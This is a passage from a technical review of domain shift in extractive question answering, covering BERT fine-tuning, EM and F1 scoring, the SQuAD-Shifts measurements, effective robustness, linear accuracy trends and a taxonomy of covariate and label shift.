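# Domain shift in question answering with fine-tuned language models, and adaptation with unlabelled text

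## Extractive question answering, domains and the rules of adapting without labels

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. From 2018 on, developers usually built such systems by taking a language model trained on billions of words of general text and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on tens of thousands of questions with marked answers. The best-known set of such questions is about Wikipedia passages, and systems built for it do worse on other kinds of text. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 of these systems on Amazon product reviews and found that scores fell by an average of 17.4 points on a 100-point scale.

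A distribution shift occurs when the data a model handles in use differ from its training data. It is called a domain shift when the difference lies in the kind of text. The direct remedy is to write new questions and answers for the new kind of text and fine-tune the model again. Domain adaptation with unlabelled text is a cheaper alternative that tries to recover the lost accuracy using passages nobody has annotated.

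### From predicting words to marking answers

Pretraining needs no annotators, because the text itself holds the right answers. For BERT, the model under much of the early work on this problem, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in each sequence at random and trained the network to predict them from everything around them. For a hidden token $w_i$ in the corrupted text $\tilde{x}$, the training loss is the cross-entropy

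$$-\log p(w_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

which is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls. Models of the GPT family train on next-word prediction instead. Their loss at position $t$ is $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$, so each position has access only to the text on its left. How well a model predicts the words of a given kind of text is its language-modelling capability for that text. BERT's pretraining corpus consisted of 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, with no product reviews or medical abstracts in it.

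The direction of prediction in pretraining matters a good deal for selecting spans. Devlin and colleagues pretrained two otherwise identical models, one to predict hidden words and the other to predict each next word from left to right, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia questions. The hidden-word model reached an F1 score (defined below) of 87.9 and the left-to-right model 77.8. The gap makes sense because seeing the words after a given word helps a model decide whether the answer begins there. Adding a layer that read the text in both directions raised the left-to-right model's score only to 84.9.

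Fine-tuning adds very little machinery. The input is the question, a separator and the passage, and the network's last layer gives a vector $T_i$ for each token $i$. Two new vectors, $S$ for "start" and $E$ for "end", turn these into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{start}}(i)=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}},\qquad P_{\text{end}}(i)=\frac{e^{E\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{E\cdot T_j}}.$$

If the marked answer runs from token $s$ to token $e$, the loss is $-\log P_{\text{start}}(s)-\log P_{\text{end}}(e)$, the same cross-entropy as before but over positions in the passage instead of words in a vocabulary. At test time the system returns the span from token $i$ to token $j$ with the highest $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, subject to $j\ge i$. In the smaller version of BERT each $T_i$ has 768 components, so the answer layer adds 1,536 new parameters to the 110 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning changes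 all 110 million, however, so it can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores recur in nearly every study of extractive question answering. Both come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built from Wikipedia. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. If precision $P$ is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall $R$ the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, then

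$$F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the prediction is scored against the one it matches best. The final score is the average over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

One SQuAD passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity". If a system returns "under gravity", EM is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. The same error lowers F1 less when the answer is longer. Another question on that passage has the reference answer "within a cloud". If a system returns "crystals within a cloud", two of its three words are correct after the article is removed, and F1 is 80%. EM therefore falls faster than F1 when a model finds the right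 place in the passage but gets the answer's boundaries wrong.

People also lose points over where an answer starts and ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others and got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches were over inessential words, such as "movement of the" before "monsoon trough". A score of 100 is therefore not a sensible target for a model.

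### Which target data the rules allow

The source domain is the kind of text that has labelled question-answer pairs, on which the model is fine-tuned. The target domain is the kind of text on which it must answer questions. In most experiments Wikipedia is the source, partly because it was affordable to annotate. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $9 an hour and allowed four minutes for each of 23,215 paragraphs, which comes to roughly $14,000 for the questions. Annotation at that price depends on text that any crowdworker can read. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Language Models for Reading Comprehension*, point out that crowdsourcing fails where documents hold personal information or demand expert knowledge. BioASQ, a yearly biomedical challenge launched in 2012, relies on experts for its questions. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues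 (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, put the training set from all its earlier editions at 5,729 questions, compared with 107,785 questions in SQuAD.

Studies differ in how much target data they allow, so readers cannot compare results without knowing which rule each study followed. All the settings below allow the use of all the labelled data from the source domain.

| Setting | Target passages | Target questions | Target answers |
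|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | yes | no | no |
| Passages and questions | yes | yes | no |
| Few labels | yes | for a small sample | for the same sample |

The passages-only rule fits an organisation that has documents, such as technical manuals, but no users yet. Nishida and colleagues work under this rule, as do Wang, Gan and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Machine Reading Comprehension*. Once a system is running, users supply the questions and only the answers are missing. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) assume this situation in *QA Domain Adaptation using Hidden Space Augmentation and Self-Supervised Contrastive Adaptation*. For the few-labels setting, *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (2022) allows all target passages plus 1,000 annotated pairs, about 1 to 1.5% of the original training sets.

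In each case, the adapted model is compared with two others. The no-adaptation baseline is the source-trained model, used on the target domain unchanged. The target-trained reference is trained with labelled target data, and the difference in accuracy between it and the baseline shows roughly how much adaptation could recover.

Wang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much each kind of target data helps when a reader is moved from Wikipedia to news. Their reader, which predates BERT, scored 52.8 F1 without adaptation, 54.2 with target passages and machine-written questions, and 54.6 when real target questions replaced the machine-written ones. Fine-tuning on 5% of the labelled target data, a few thousand pairs at most, gave 62.7 without any special adaptation method, and the full labelled set gave 69.1. These results suggest that a small number of answers helps far more than unanswered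 questions do, but they cover only one adaptation method, and another might make better use of the questions.

The phrase "without labels" can also be misleading. At the end of training, Wang and colleagues keep the version of the model that scored best on the target domain's development set, which contains answers. A team with no labelled target data could not make this choice.

### Why missing questions break the standard recipe

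Unsupervised domain adaptation starts from labelled source examples $(x^s, y^s)$ and unlabelled target inputs $x^t$. For a photo classifier, $x^t$ is a photo, and only its label is missing. In question answering, the input is a pair $x=(p,q)$ of passage and question, and the output is the answer $a$. The passages-only setting supplies only $p^t$, so the target questions are missing as well as the answers.

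The standard adaptation methods all need both the questions and the passages from the target domain. One family trains the network until a domain classifier cannot predict from its internal vectors whether an input came from the source or the target. Another has the source-trained model answer the target inputs, then trains it on those answers as if they were correct. *Domain Adaptation for Question Answering via Question Classification* (2022) includes a baseline of the first kind and one that alternates the two, and both use question-passage inputs from both domains. Without the target questions $q^t$, the model has nothing to answer, so the second family cannot be used. The first is hardly more usable, because BERT processes the question and passage together. Each passage word's vector therefore depends on the question, and the vectors of a passage alone differ from those the answer layer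 will receive in use.

Nishida and colleagues conclude that standard unsupervised domain adaptation does not apply here, and liken the problem to zero-shot adaptation, where a model lacks even unlabelled inputs of the right form. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Wang and colleagues generated a question for each target passage to complete the input, then applied a domain classifier in the usual way, though their method inherits the generator's errors. Nishida and colleagues instead trained on hidden-word prediction, which needs only the passage.

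### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the evidence:

- SQuAD: 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles, by crowdworkers who had the paragraph in front of them.
- NewsQA: questions on CNN articles from crowdworkers who saw only the headline and summary, with answers that others marked in the full text.
- BioASQ: questions from biomedical experts, paired with abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research.
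- DuoRC: questions about films, written from Wikipedia's plot summary and answered from IMDb's, so that question and passage share few words.
- Natural Questions: queries that people typed into Google, with answers marked in a Wikipedia page.
- SQuAD-Shifts: the four test sets of Miller and colleagues, with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

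Most of these datasets differ from SQuAD in more than their text, since the questions also come from different people under different instructions. The exception is SQuAD-Shifts, for which Miller and colleagues repeated the SQuAD collection procedure almost exactly, including the worker qualifications and inflation-adjusted pay, so that only the source text would change.

Adaptation studies use several of the other datasets in converted form. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 datasets to one format in which the answer must appear word for word in the first 800 tokens of the passage. For BioASQ, it dropped every abstract that did not contain the exact answer, which left about 1,500 development examples and no training set. A "BioASQ" score in an extractive study therefore measures performance on an easier and narrower task than the BioASQ challenge itself.

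### How practice had changed by 2026

Few teams would now begin with a span selector. Nentidis and colleagues report that most of the 45 teams in the 2026 BioASQ question answering task used retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a search component finds relevant documents, and a large language model such as a GPT-5 variant, Gemini or Claude writes the answer from them. These models are instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow many kinds of written requests, so they can attempt biomedical questions without first being fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions. Retrieval adds a source of error, because the search component can miss the passage that contains the answer, whereas SQuAD always supplies that passage with the question.

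A generative model has no start and end vectors and, according to *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026), no built-in way to point at its input. It can copy the text with tags around the span, give numeric positions, which requires accurate counting, or repeat the span's words, which is ambiguous if they occur more than once. Without task-specific training, such models still do about as well on span tasks as fine-tuned encoders (models of BERT's type). *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) attributes the switch to generative models to the encoders' need for large labelled datasets and retraining in each new domain.

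Scoring has had to change as instruction-tuned models have taken on extractive question answering. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models on four reading datasets, two of them built on Wikipedia questions that require several steps. On one of these, HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 EM and 26.1 F1, while a second language model judged 84.6% of its answers correct. Most of the answers that failed EM were correct but worded differently. Across 1,288 answers that people also judged, the correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model. Some evaluations now use both kinds of score. *ScalableRAG* (2026) has a model reduce each response to its final answer, then scores that answer with EM, F1 and a judge model. An EM score from a 2019 span selector is therefore not comparable with one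 from a 2025 chat model, even on identical questions.

Span selection is still used where exact wording matters. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system for computational linguistics papers that returns only verbatim passages, to rule out invented answers. A 150-million-parameter encoder selected spans best, with a word-level F1 of 53.6 against 48.7 for the strongest prompted large model. The test had only 100 query-passage pairs, so the size of this lead is uncertain. The encoder's training data had no human labels. Instead, a large model, Qwen 3.6 35B, marked the spans that answered machine-written queries about papers from the same collection. This amounts to the passages-only setting with a language model in place of the annotators.

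## How much accuracy is lost when the text changes

When a model trained on SQuAD does worse on NewsQA, some unknown part of the loss comes from the change of task, since even human scores on the two differ by about 10 F1 points. SQuAD-Shifts removes most of that uncertainty because Miller and colleagues changed only the source text and ran the same systems on all four test sets.

### Repeating SQuAD on four kinds of text

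For the Wikipedia set, the team sampled 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, excluding any already in SQuAD's training or development data, and used the text from around June 2016, when SQuAD was released. The other sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team matched passage lengths to SQuAD's because longer passages could have made one set harder than another. One crowdworker wrote and answered up to five questions on each paragraph, and at least two others then answered each question.

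SQuAD's leaderboard required every team to upload a working system, so the researchers could run more than 100 of them. The systems ranged from BiDAF, which predates BERT, to BERT and its successor XLNet. All of them kept their original weights and settings, so their scores are baselines without adaptation.

| New test set | Questions | Average model loss (F1) | Average human loss (F1) | Slope of line | R² |
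|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | small | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The last two columns describe a straight-line fit between old and new scores. The models lost less than 4 points on edited newspaper prose, so a new source of text is not enough to cause a large loss. They lost about four times as much on Reddit posts and product reviews.

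### Why worn-out test questions are not the cause

By 2020 developers had been testing on the same SQuAD questions for almost four years and keeping the designs that scored well. Reusing a test set this way can raise scores without improving general ability, which is called adaptive overfitting. If the SQuAD scores were inflated, some of the drop on Amazon reviews would come from that inflation rather than from the change in text.

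To separate the two, let $L$ be a model's loss, here 100 minus its F1. Let $S$ be the original test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the whole population of Wikipedia questions it came from, and let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the new test set and its population. The extra loss on the new set then splits into three parts:

$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{change of text}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

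The text in the fresh Wikipedia set is almost the same kind as in the original test set, and the sampling error is small, with 95% confidence intervals averaging ±0.6 F1. The average loss of 1.5 points there is therefore a fair estimate of overfitting to the original set, plus any effect of small differences in how the researchers hired their workers. Overfitting does not depend on the new test set, so it adds the same amount to the loss on Amazon reviews. It can account for about 1.5 of the 17.4 points lost on those reviews, and the change of text has to account for nearly all the rest.

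Two other results are also evidence against overfitting. Miller and colleagues found that new scores plotted against old ones form a straight line. Overfitting should bend the plot downwards at the top, because the designers of the newest and highest-scoring systems had the most feedback from the test. Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the hidden test set with scores on SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public and which developers consult constantly. All but three systems scored nearly the same on both.

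The gap between the two Wikipedia sets is larger in exact match (EM) than in F1. BERT-Large lost 4.9 EM points on the new set and XLNet lost 5.7, but three of the researchers lost between 5.1 and 6.6 on the same questions. Since people lost about as much as the models did, the most likely cause is that the new reference answers agree less about where a span should begin and end, which has little effect on F1.

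### Why harder questions are not the whole cause

To check whether the Amazon questions were harder or had worse reference answers, the graduate students and postdocs on the team first practised on 500 training questions each, comparing their answers with the references. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set in the crowdworkers' interface. They matched the best models on the original SQuAD and did much better than every model on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets. Their scores fell by an average of 3.0 points on Amazon reviews.

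If general difficulty or bad reference answers explained the whole 17.4-point loss, people should have lost about as much. They lost 3 points, which is a rough estimate of how much those factors contribute and leaves around 14 points that only models lose. Filtering out incorrect, ungrammatical and malformed questions by hand also barely changed the results. The human baseline is limited because the readers were few, highly educated and the study's own authors. It also cannot rule out that some questions are hard for models for reasons a person would not notice.

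### BERT-Large on Amazon reviews

BERT-Large scored 92.7 F1 on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, a loss of 11.9 points. Skilled human readers score around 95 on SQuAD and lose 3 points on the reviews, which puts them at about 92. BERT-Large was about 2 points behind people on SQuAD and about 11 behind on the reviews.

Most other systems did worse. One version of BiDAF fell by 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2. UnsupervisedQA V1 lost only 9.8 points, less than BERT-Large, but it started at just 54.7 on SQuAD and ended at 45.0, so BERT-Large is still the better choice for answering questions about reviews. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of robustness when models have different starting scores.

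### The straight line between source and target scores

Miller and colleagues plotted each system's score on a new test set against its SQuAD score. For each new set, the points lie close to a straight line. On Amazon reviews the slope is 1.36, so a system 10 points ahead of another on SQuAD tends to be 13.6 points ahead on reviews. Progress on Wikipedia questions therefore carries over, but the gap between SQuAD and Amazon scores closes slowly. A model that began at BERT-Large's scores and improved at this rate would reach only 90.7 on Amazon when its SQuAD score reached 100.

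Raw scores are an awkward scale for such lines, because a one-point gain halves the remaining errors at 98% but removes only 2% of them at 50%. Researchers therefore often plot scores on the probit scale, which replaces a score $p$, written as a proportion, with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Scores of 50%, 80%, 90% and 99% become 0, 0.84, 1.28 and 2.33. The step from 80% to 90% is 0.44 on this scale, while the step from 50% to 60% is 0.25. The logit scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the ends in a similar way. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compared models ranging from kernel machines to convolutional neural networks, reports much more precise linear trends on either scale than on raw accuracy.

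A simple model of skill and difficulty shows how such a line could arise. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) proposed it for image classifiers. Suppose model $j$ has skill $s_j$, and the difficulty $\tau$ of test items follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the model gets an item right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. Averaging over all items gives an accuracy of

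$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

so the probit of the accuracy, $z_j$, is a linear function of skill. A second test set with mean difficulty $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma'^2$ gives another linear function of the same skill. Eliminating $s_j$ from the pair leaves

$$z'_j=\sqrt{\frac{1+\sigma^2}{1+\sigma'^2}}\;z_j+\frac{\mu-\mu'}{\sqrt{1+\sigma'^2}}.$$

Models of every design lie on this line. Harder target text (a larger $\mu'$) lowers the line, and the spread of difficulty sets its slope. A model can be off the line only if the target questions are easier or harder for it than for other models of equal skill. In these terms, adaptation works when it makes questions about reviews easier for the adapted model without an equal improvement on Wikipedia questions.

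The skill model is only one possible explanation, and it fits F1 imperfectly because F1 gives partial credit, while the model assumes each answer is either right or wrong. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) warns that the good probit fit may be a coincidence. On the image data it analyses, a line made of straight segments fitted the raw scores almost exactly as well, with an R² of 0.997. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved even on the probit scale when the data contain spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. A line fitted to one pair of domains therefore summarises the models tested so far, and a new kind of model may not follow it.

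### Effective robustness, with an example

Since source accuracy predicts so much of target accuracy, a fair measure of robustness has to subtract what it predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness for this purpose. Researchers fit a baseline curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, one that turns a source score into an expected target score. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

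$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big),$$

or its height above the curve. As an invented example, let the baseline subtract 0.6 from the source score on the probit scale. For a source score of 80 this means $0.84-0.60=0.24$, and $\Phi(0.24)$ is about 59.5%.

| Model | Source score | Expected target score | Actual target score | Raw drop | Effective robustness |
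|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 59.5 | 68.0 | 12.0 | +8.5 |

Model B's score drops less than A's, but B sits on the same line, so it is no more robust than its source score implies. Model C is 8.5 points above the line. But if a developer made C by applying a robustness method to B, the method lowered the target score from 75.2 to 68.0 and is not worth using. The 2020 paper therefore adds relative robustness, the change in target accuracy that a method causes, which here is −7.2 points. By its standard, a useful method should produce a model above the line and have positive relative robustness. Few of the 204 image models in its collection met both conditions, and none scored high on both measures.

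For image classifiers, more labelled source data seems to improve accuracy on shifted data only as much as the line relating source accuracy to shifted accuracy predicts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that randomly subsampling the training set changed accuracy but not effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted accuracy is above that line. If the same holds for question answering, training on more Wikipedia questions would improve answers about product reviews only as much as the line predicts.

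### Architecture, size and training method

Miller and colleagues tested the systems that teams happened to submit, whereas Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues set out to vary one design choice at a time in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). They evaluated over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the source, and the 15 targets were the four SQuAD-Shifts sets and 11 sets from the MRQA collection, including NewsQA, BioASQ and DuoRC. On a logit scale, they fitted the baseline to models that had a span-selection layer and were fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, then measured how far above it other models were on average.

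Architecture made no difference. Encoders (BERT, RoBERTa), left-to-right models, or decoders (GPT-2, GPT-J), and models that combine the two (T5, BART) all fell on one line once the researchers had given each a span-selection layer and fine-tuned it. Their pretraining corpora differed, though, so a worse corpus could in principle have masked a benefit from architecture. To test the effect of size with corpus and architecture fixed, the researchers compared small and large versions within the BERT family and within the GPT-2 family, and found no strong link between the number of parameters and effective robustness.

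The fine-tuning method also made little difference. Some methods freeze almost all of a pretrained model and train only a small set of parameters. Adapters, for example, are small trainable modules inserted between frozen layers, while LoRA trains a compact correction to each weight matrix. On average, these methods were neither more nor less robust than full fine-tuning, although they might be expected to keep more of the model's general ability because most of the pretrained weights stay unchanged. RXF and FreeLB, which train on slightly perturbed inputs to improve robustness, did not raise models above the line either. The clearest exceptions were models that answered from a prompt without fine-tuning, with or without a few worked examples in the prompt, and models fine-tuned on a few examples to write the answer as text.

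Most models were trained only once, though retraining RoBERTa-Large with different random seeds had little effect on its robustness. SQuAD was the only source domain, so the results might differ for models trained on news or biomedical questions. Some of the 15 datasets also behave differently from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, a better SQuAD score brought smaller gains than elsewhere. On DROP, whose questions often need arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then much faster.

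The choice of target datasets matters too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked SQuAD-trained span selectors that are still among the most downloaded question-answering models, along with others they trained themselves. One ranking used scores on five other datasets. The other used the accuracy each model loses on questions that it cannot solve by a shortcut, such as choosing the span closest to words from the question. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

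Scores on NewsQA agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking, at 0.75, as did scores on SQuAD's own validation set, at 0.70. Agreement was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. A team that used NewsQA or Natural Questions to pick its most robust model could end up with one that relies on shortcuts 23% more. Averaging scores across all five datasets does not solve this, because some single datasets agreed with the ranking better than the average did. A model's position above or below the line on a mixed set of targets is therefore weaker evidence than its position on SQuAD-Shifts, where only the text changes.

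### Measurements on newer models

Models that answer from a prompt also lose accuracy when a passage is edited but its domain stays the same. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on edited versions of the reading passages in four question-answering datasets. Accuracy fell as the edited passage moved further in meaning from the original. People answering the same questions showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the questions were still answerable. The 2020 human baseline supports a similar inference, though these edits are a smaller change than a move from Wikipedia to product reviews.

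In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) returned to SQuAD-Shifts. They mainly studied whether behaviour that a model learns on one topic, such as giving unsafe medical advice, spreads to others, and they used SQuAD to check their results on a task with reference answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer generative model, on 2,048 SQuAD examples, about 2% of the dataset. Each run updated only three consecutive layers. They varied which layers they trained and swept the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, so that the resulting models differed widely in how well they learned the task.

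They scored each run by F1 on 256 questions from SQuAD's validation set and 256 from each target set. The targets were the SQuAD-Shifts domains and XQuAD, which has SQuAD-style questions in other languages. For each group of layers and each target, they fitted a straight line on the probit scale, and 16 of the 22 fits had an R² of at least 0.9. The linear relationship that Miller's team found across more than 100 systems thus also appears, with some scatter, across runs of a single, much newer model that generates its answers as text.

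The slope was steepest when the team trained the earliest layers, and it fell almost steadily as training moved towards the last ones. On the probit scale, a given improvement on SQuAD therefore brought a larger improvement on the other domains and languages when the team trained early layers. Awadalla and colleagues compared adapters and LoRA with full fine-tuning, but did not compare early layers with late ones, so their results do not contradict this.

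A steeper line can start lower and overtake a flatter one only at SQuAD scores that the runs seldom reach, so the slopes alone do not show which layers to train for the best score on Amazon reviews. The samples are also small. The ±0.6 F1 interval that Miller's team obtained on 7,938 questions would widen to about ±3.3 on 256, nearly as large as the 3.8-point loss they measured on the New York Times.

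## What differs between domains, and what fine-tuning adds to the loss

The losses that Miller and colleagues measured came almost entirely from the change of text, but moving from one dataset to another usually changes other things too. Which of these change matters, because unlabelled target passages give information about the text but not about, for example, how long the annotators wanted answers to be.

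### What can change between two domains

There is no agreed definition of a domain. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, uses the word loosely for collections of texts that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, phone calls or biomedical papers. Probability allows a more exact description. If $c$ is a passage, $q$ a question and $a$ an answer, a question-answering dataset is a sample from

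$$p(c,q,a)=p(c)\;p(q\mid c)\;p(a\mid c,q).$$

The three factors describe the texts, the questions people ask about a given text, and the answers they accept. Vocabulary, style and document format belong to $p(c)$.

In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022) took systems trained on Wikipedia questions and tested them on seven datasets drawn from PubMed, Stack Overflow, news sites and other sources. Each system has a retriever, which finds passages, and a reader, which writes an answer from them. Vocabulary caused some of the retriever errors. In a Wikipedia question about the "plants" of Narora, Kakrapar and Tarapur, the word means power stations, but in PubMed it usually means organisms.

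Differences in format caused other losses. When the team pooled the passages from all the target collections, a retriever called Spider picked too many short passages, and its accuracy on its own source questions fell by about 15%. Leaving out passages of fewer than 50 words restored it. Some format problems are harder to find. On the New York Times set, the top SQuAD model, XLNet, lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, so it was usually finding the right place but returning a slightly wrong string. Miller's team suspected unusual punctuation characters and standardised them, but the loss remained.

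Questions vary in form as well as content. CliCR, a dataset built on medical case reports, has sentences with a blank to fill in, whereas SQuAD has ordinary questions. Dua's team tested the effect of answer types on BioASQ. They generated training questions around 50,000 names and terms, always took passages from Wikipedia, and varied only the mix of answer types. The reader's F1 was 33.5 with randomly drawn answers, 39.1 with an even mix of types, and 41.3 when the mix copied the answers in BioASQ's training set. A team would need target labels to know that last mix.

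### Covariate, label and full shift

The standard taxonomy merges passage and question into one input $x=(c,q)$, calls the answer $y$, and writes $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. With $s$ for source and $t$ for target, a covariate shift changes the inputs but not the rule that leads from input to answer:

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

SQuAD-Shifts comes close to this, since its annotators followed the same instructions throughout. If a review mentions that a blender lasted six weeks and the question is how long it lasted, the right span is "six weeks", as it would be in an encyclopedia article.

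A label shift is the reverse:

$$p_s(x)=p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)\neq p_t(y\mid x).$$

One NewsQA passage reports that the boxer Vernor Forrest was shot dead in southwest Atlanta, Georgia. The question is where he was killed, and the reference answer is "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia". Annotators told to mark the shortest sufficient answer would mark "Atlanta". A model that had learned this shorter convention would get an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 40 on the NewsQA reference, even though its answer was correct.

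In a full shift, both parts differ. CliCR has a passage on koilonychia, a nail disorder, that gives "exposure to high altitude" as a cause. The item is a sentence with its subject missing rather than a question, and the expected answer is "High altitude exposure". The text is very unlike Wikipedia, and the answer does not occur word for word in the passage, so a span selector cannot get an exact match.

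The names vary between papers. Dua and colleagues called the same shift "label shift" in 2022 and "concept shift" in the published version (2023). Many statisticians use "label shift" for a different case, in which $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. Below, "label shift" has the 2022 meaning.

### Question types explain little of the SQuAD-Shifts loss

Perhaps the new test sets simply hold more questions of the difficult kinds. Miller and colleagues checked this with three ways of sorting questions, all borrowed from the original SQuAD study. For each one they measured a model's score $F_k$ on SQuAD questions of type $k$, then worked out the score it would get if the types occurred in the proportions $w_k$ of the new set:

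$$\hat F_{\text{new}}=\sum_k w_k^{\text{new}}\,F_k .$$

If the mix of types caused the loss, this prediction would fall about as far as the real score did.

The sets differed only slightly in answer type. For example, the New York Times set had more names of people, and the Amazon set had more adjective phrases. Reweighting by answer type explained a small fraction of the drops in performance, as did reweighting by syntactic divergence, which measures how much the grammatical structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. The Reddit and Amazon sets had slightly more questions with low divergence, which should have made them easier, if anything.

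The team labelled 192 randomly chosen questions from each set by hand, by the type of reasoning required. A question could fall into several categories.

| Share of questions (%) | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| World knowledge needed to match wording | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
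| Several sentences needed | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |

The domains differ most clearly in how many questions use different words from the passage and require outside knowledge to connect the two. For example, a question might ask about a coffee maker when the review only mentions a Keurig. About a fifth of the questions on Reddit and Amazon are of this kind, compared with 8.3% on SQuAD. In the samples, that is 39 questions on Reddit and 16 on SQuAD, a difference too large to be sampling error.

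Yet reweighting by reasoning type explained virtually none of the drops, and this one category could not have explained them alone. Its share rose by 12 percentage points on Reddit. Even a model that scored 100 on every other question and 0 on these would lose only 12 F1 points from that change, less than the average real loss of 14.0. The share of questions that need several sentences does not explain the drops either. It is 16.7% on both the New York Times and Amazon sets, where models lost 3.8 and 17.4 points respectively.

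Reweighting assumes that a model's score on each type of question stays the same on the new text. Its failure therefore suggests that models do worse on Reddit and Amazon questions than on SQuAD questions of the same type. World knowledge could still matter in a way this analysis misses, if reviews require knowledge that is harder for a model to supply than what Wikipedia articles require.

### A test for the type of shift

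Dua and colleagues designed a test to help teams choose a remedy for domain shift. It uses a source-trained system and 100 labelled target examples to classify the shift and predict whether generated training data will help, without training a model on the target domain.

The first half looks at the input. The retriever gives every passage in the sample a score $R(q,c)$ for each question, and dividing by the total yields a distribution:

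$$p(q,c)=\frac{R(q,c)}{\sum_k R(q,c_k)}.$$

The researchers compare the retriever's probability distribution over passages with a uniform distribution, which represents blind guessing, and with a "gold" distribution that puts all the probability on the correct passage. They measure each distance with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around. The input score in the table below is the distance from uniform minus the distance from gold. If the score is positive, the retriever's distribution is closer to gold than to uniform, and the input counts as compatible with the source.

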